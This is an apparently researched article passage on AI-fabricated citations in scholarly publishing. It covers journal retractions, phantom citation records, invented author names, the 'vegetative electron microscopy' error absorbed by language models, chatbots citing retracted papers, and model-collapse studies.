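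The second paper, "Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong", was published in a Springer Nature journal and retracted only two months later, on 15 December 2025. Its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and its corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor there. In November, Retraction Watch (2025) had mentioned what is evidently this case in a news roundup. A university had found nonexistent AI-generated references, the professor said the content was not fabricated, and the journal defended the work. According to 李 and 梅, the university told the media that Yip had asked for the retraction and had given up his posts as associate dean and in research administration. It also said the student would go through its disciplinary procedure.

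The third paper appeared in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* on 13 November 2025. It criticised PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, as open to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism". PubPeer's users soon examined the paper's references. Five of the 17 do not appear to exist, and three more have wrong links or DOIs, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One reference credits Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 article in *Nature* that he didn't write. A DOI for a supposed article by John Ioannidis of Stanford leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

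Six days after publication, the journal added a note promising to act after an investigation. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not updated the article a year later.

| Paper | Faulty references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PNAS commentary | Most of about a dozen | Retracted after nine months |
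| Higher education editorial | At least 9 of 31 | Retracted after six months |
| Hong Kong fertility paper | Several | Retracted after two months |
| DARU paper on PubPeer | 5 of 17 nonexistent, 3 with wrong links | Editor's note only, after a year |

The DARU paper has a larger share of faulty references than the editorial but is still there, possibly because of who is in charge of the decision. Mohammad Abdollahi, the journal's editor-in-chief, is also the paper's last author. Tehran University of Medical Sciences owns the journal, and Springer Nature, which publishes it for the university, called the matter "a complex case". The education journal's editors had the same conflict of interest, but the publisher's integrity team investigated that case. In the Hong Kong case, the corresponding author wanted the paper withdrawn, which removes the usual reason for delay.

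### When a correction is enough

The Committee on Publication Ethics advises editors to correct a paper when a small part of otherwise reliable work is misleading, and to retract it when the findings are unreliable. When references are fabricated, editors therefore need to ask how much of the paper would hold up without them. The dental journal that had miscited Guillaume Cabanac's preprint corrected one reference and did not retract the article, which seems right.

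A clinician at a hospital in Sheffield could not find two of the references in an article on mental health care after bowel surgery, published in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, and asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite looked in the journal issues where the cited articles should have been and found different ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds ‘preposterous number’ of fake references in paper from Springer Nature* (2026). Twelve of the 14 references did not exist, too many for a correction to fix.

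The PNAS commentary and the education editorial also had little other support, because neither reported data of its own. The Hong Kong paper is a harder case. If its population statistics were sound, as Yip maintained, a correction might have replaced the missing sources and left the analysis in place. Retracting it makes sense only if the interpretation depended heavily on those sources, or if the journal no longer trusted the rest of the paper.

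Editors can learn a lot by asking authors which work they meant. The NeurIPS authors whose paper had the Mineclip reference could name a real paper, while the education editors could not satisfy their publisher. The answer isn't conclusive, because an author can find a suitable source afterwards, as the White House did for the MAHA report. Asking for notes or downloaded files from before publication would be a stricter test. The PNAS authors, for example, should still have had their PubMed numbers.

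Readers cannot always tell from a retraction notice how much fake references contributed to the decision. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on biased algorithms by an American high school student, who had used AI to find and understand sources without checking them. But the journal also cited evidence of manipulated peer review and declined to give details. The British Educational Research Association's journals retracted 19 papers that year, nine months after the campaigner Stephen Vainker complained about "AI slop" in the journals. The stated reason was failures of peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* (2026). Topaz and his colleagues want retraction databases to record fabricated references as a separate category, which would at least allow such cases to be counted.

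People whose names appear on invented works seldom hear of it. But when *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article with hallucinated citations, its editor wrote to apologise to all six scholars the article had falsely cited (Retraction Watch, *Above and beyond*, 2026). One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

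### Misconduct or carelessness

In a commentary published with the Lancet audit, Howard Bauchner of Boston University, a former editor of *JAMA*, argued that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and that institutions should treat the fabrication as misconduct. Topaz and his colleagues ask for a prompt correction or retraction where the fabricated references affect a paper's conclusions. Bauchner's rule is easier to apply, but under it most of the papers on the audit's list would have been retracted over only one or two references each.

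American rules for government-funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and exclude honest error. Fabrication means making up data or results, so it is debatable whether an invented reference counts. Hosseini and Resnik think it does only when the cited work serves as data. Recklessness, which means indifference to a known risk, is more useful here. OpenAI warned users about false answers when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, so by 2025 a researcher who asked a chatbot for ten sources and pasted them in unread could hardly claim not to know the risk.

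The PNAS authors have a better excuse, since many people would not expect a formatting request to change which papers they cite. Abdollahi gave Retraction Watch a stranger explanation for the DARU paper. He said two of its authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, and that this had caused the problem. If so, they were trying to be careful but used an unsuitable tool. The paper's acknowledgements mention AI only for "partial language editing". Abdollahi added that the journal's plagiarism and AI-text detectors had found nothing wrong, but such programs do not check whether a cited work exists.

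A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's first story about the education editorial made the simpler objection that nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. This is a strong argument against authors who got their sources from a chatbot, but a weaker one against those who gave a chatbot real sources and got false ones back.

A journal editor can withdraw an unreliable paper without proving what its authors intended, and leave the question of misconduct to their university. arXiv's ban doesn't depend on intent either, because it punishes the failure to check.

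### How a nonexistent paper gains citations

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in bibliographies, and these can keep a fabricated reference circulating even if no chatbot repeats it. The entries are labeled "[CITATION]" and usually have no abstract or link to a text, but they do have a citation count. Tay explains that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar apparently show no record of a cited work that they can't match to a document.

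Such a record is useful for an old book or a report that exists only on paper. But if the work doesn't exist, someone searching the topic still finds a title, two familiar names and a respectable number of citations, and may cite the work too.

Tay examined a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations and was credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, two education researchers who have written together on related subjects. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but they come from poor journals whose dates may be false, so this example doesn't prove much. The citations of Van der Geer's made-up article are stronger evidence that people can cite nonexistent papers without chatbots.

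Citation databases also contain large errors that involve no invention. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) reports that many citations of articles in the publisher's journals have been credited to the wrong article, mainly because the journals replaced page numbers with article numbers.

Chatbots can invent new references and also wrongly confirm that existing false ones are real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper, it answered that the paper existed and, as evidence, linked to another journal's page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot probably can't read its records directly, but Tay points out that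 library catalogues and reference managers spread the same details to pages that a chatbot can read.

Fabricated references reach teachers too. Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* describes an education lecturer who asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a copy of a 2023 paper on online teaching, hoping to share it with his students. The paper carried their names but did not exist. Topaz worries about real papers that contain fabricated references. He told 林 that researchers go on citing these papers, with no warning or correction attached.

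### Authors who do not exist

Some published papers now have invented authors. When asked to make up an expert, a language model tends to choose from a small set of names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave several models 30 such requests each. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named the expert Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Vasquez with Marcus Chen 23% of the time.

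Real people also have these names, so a name alone doesn't prove that an author is invented, but it can be a reason to look closer. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, writes that Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work, listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. After he exposed the company, it removed her from its website.

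Brzozowski and Chung then searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with a free account can upload a document and receive a genuine DOI. They found 1,655 records attributed to the *Journal of Functional Materials* or the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither journal has an entry under that exact title in Crossref, the main register of journal articles. The uploaders had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of the records date from March and April 2026, according to dates kept by the organisation that registers Zenodo's DOIs, which users can't alter.

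The 1,655 records came from a search for the two journals, not for author names, so they don't all carry names that chatbots favour. Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author, appears on only 77 of them, less than 5%. None of the other frequent names, such as Liam Chen (74 records) and Sofia Jensen (48), turned up as a favourite in the tests of the models. Brzozowski and Chung think the same automated process produced those names too. The false dates and the burst of uploads support their view, but they acknowledge that some names they treat as invented may belong to real researchers.

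The usual check for fabricated references would not catch a citation to one of these records, because the document exists and its DOI works. The same was true of the bixonimania preprint cited in the *Cureus* article. There is little sign so far that anyone has cited the records. Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 by May 2026, and Brzozowski and Chung write that the contamination "has not yet propagated", though the headline on Maiberg's article is less cautious.

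### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented case of an error passing into language models is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which had appeared in about two dozen papers by early 2025. The phrase is nonsense. The standard technique is scanning electron microscopy, which produces an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a sample.

A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in 2022 and posted a comment on PubPeer. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, according to Retraction Watch (2025). In that article, "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy", and software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

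Most of the affected papers that Magazinov first found had authors from Iran, which suggests a different explanation, mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) think bad scans of two papers from the 1950s created the phrase, and that mistranslation independently put it into English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019.

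Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave models passages from the original papers, cut off just before the phrase, and checked whether the models produced it. Two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not, but GPT-3 and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did so consistently. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training text and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl's collection of web pages.

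The test shows that the phrase got into the models, but not that models put it into the later papers, although its use did increase in the 2020s. The Russian chemist found it in a paper that came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, and matched an advertisement offering authorship for sale. Translation software, copying between papers and AI rewriting tools are all possible causes. A model that completes a passage with the phrase also won't necessarily use it when someone asks about microscopes.

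Publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases among other problems. MDPI corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in a second paper. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though the paper it had published was about cellulose from bacteria, but later issued a correction.

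The error seems fixable, although Snoswell and colleagues suggest that it may now be permanent. Articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense are now common online, and a model trained on them may learn to reject it. A developer could also filter the phrase out of the training data, but a crude filter would remove those articles too.

### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

A retraction protects readers only if they find out about it. In a 2025 study in *Learned Publishing*, Mike Thelwall and his colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 well-publicised papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The team also asked the model whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true,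 ten times for each claim. About two-thirds of the answers were positive.

In the first test, the model was asked to assess the paper's quality, not whether the paper was still valid, so the result shows only that it didn't mention the retraction unprompted. The model also had no search tool, so it could not have learned of a retraction that came after its training.

AI tools can cite retracted papers even when they search the literature. In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* described a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT cited retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three. The magazine put similar questions to four research tools that search the literature. Elicit cited five of the 21 papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions.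 Consensus then added better data on retractions and cited only five in a repeat test two months later.

That improvement came from a better database, not a better model, and other developers could copy it cheaply. No one appears to have published the same tests on the leading models of late 2026. Human authors set a low standard for comparison. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only about 5% acknowledged the retraction.

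### Do new models learn from contaminated papers?

So far, false material has recirculated in ways that don't require training new models. An author copies a reference, Google Scholar creates a record of it, and a chatbot with search finds a page that cites it. Many people fear a larger loop, in which developers train new models on papers containing older models' errors and the new models repeat those errors in more papers. Nobody has demonstrated this loop, which would require tracing an error from a model into published papers, then into a later model's training text, and finally into that model's answers.

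The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that a model can absorb an error from the literature, but not that the error began with another model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text collected before 2020, when few scientists were writing with language models, so the phrase almost certainly came from scanning and translation errors.

In an experiment, Alber and colleagues made a model's answers more harmful, but they did so by deliberately planting misinformation in its training text. Brzozowski and Chung took up their subject after finding the name Elena Rodriguez in models further trained on text written by Claude. An earlier version of Claude favoured that name, so the invented name had passed from one model to others. But developers had deliberately generated that text for training, which is different from a model picking up a few stray papers among billions of web pages.

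In Nature in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues reported that when each new model was trained mainly on the previous model's output, the models lost rare information over several generations and began to produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found in the same year that this collapse did not occur when generated text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what developers do. Both teams measured the general quality of the output, so their results don't show whether a particular false reference would survive.

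Tay doubts that it would, because such errors make up too little of the training text to influence what a model writes. This is persuasive for fabricated references, most of which appear in a single paper, but less so for errors that recur in the same words, such as a nonsense phrase or a name that models often use. Brzozowski told Maiberg that it may soon be harder to tell from a name which model wrote a text, because pages containing these names are already feeding back into new models. His own figures don't show that yet. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 10% or less of the answers from two of the newest Claude models he tested, compared with two-thirds for Claude Sonnet 4. He and Chung infer from the numbers alone that the developer deliberately suppressed the name.

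The Columbia test offers a little direct evidence against the loop, since the models hardly ever repeated fabricated references already in print. But some of the papers containing those references were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Tay proposes a better test, taking nonexistent references that have circulated for years and checking whether models produce them more often than their frequency in the literature would predict.
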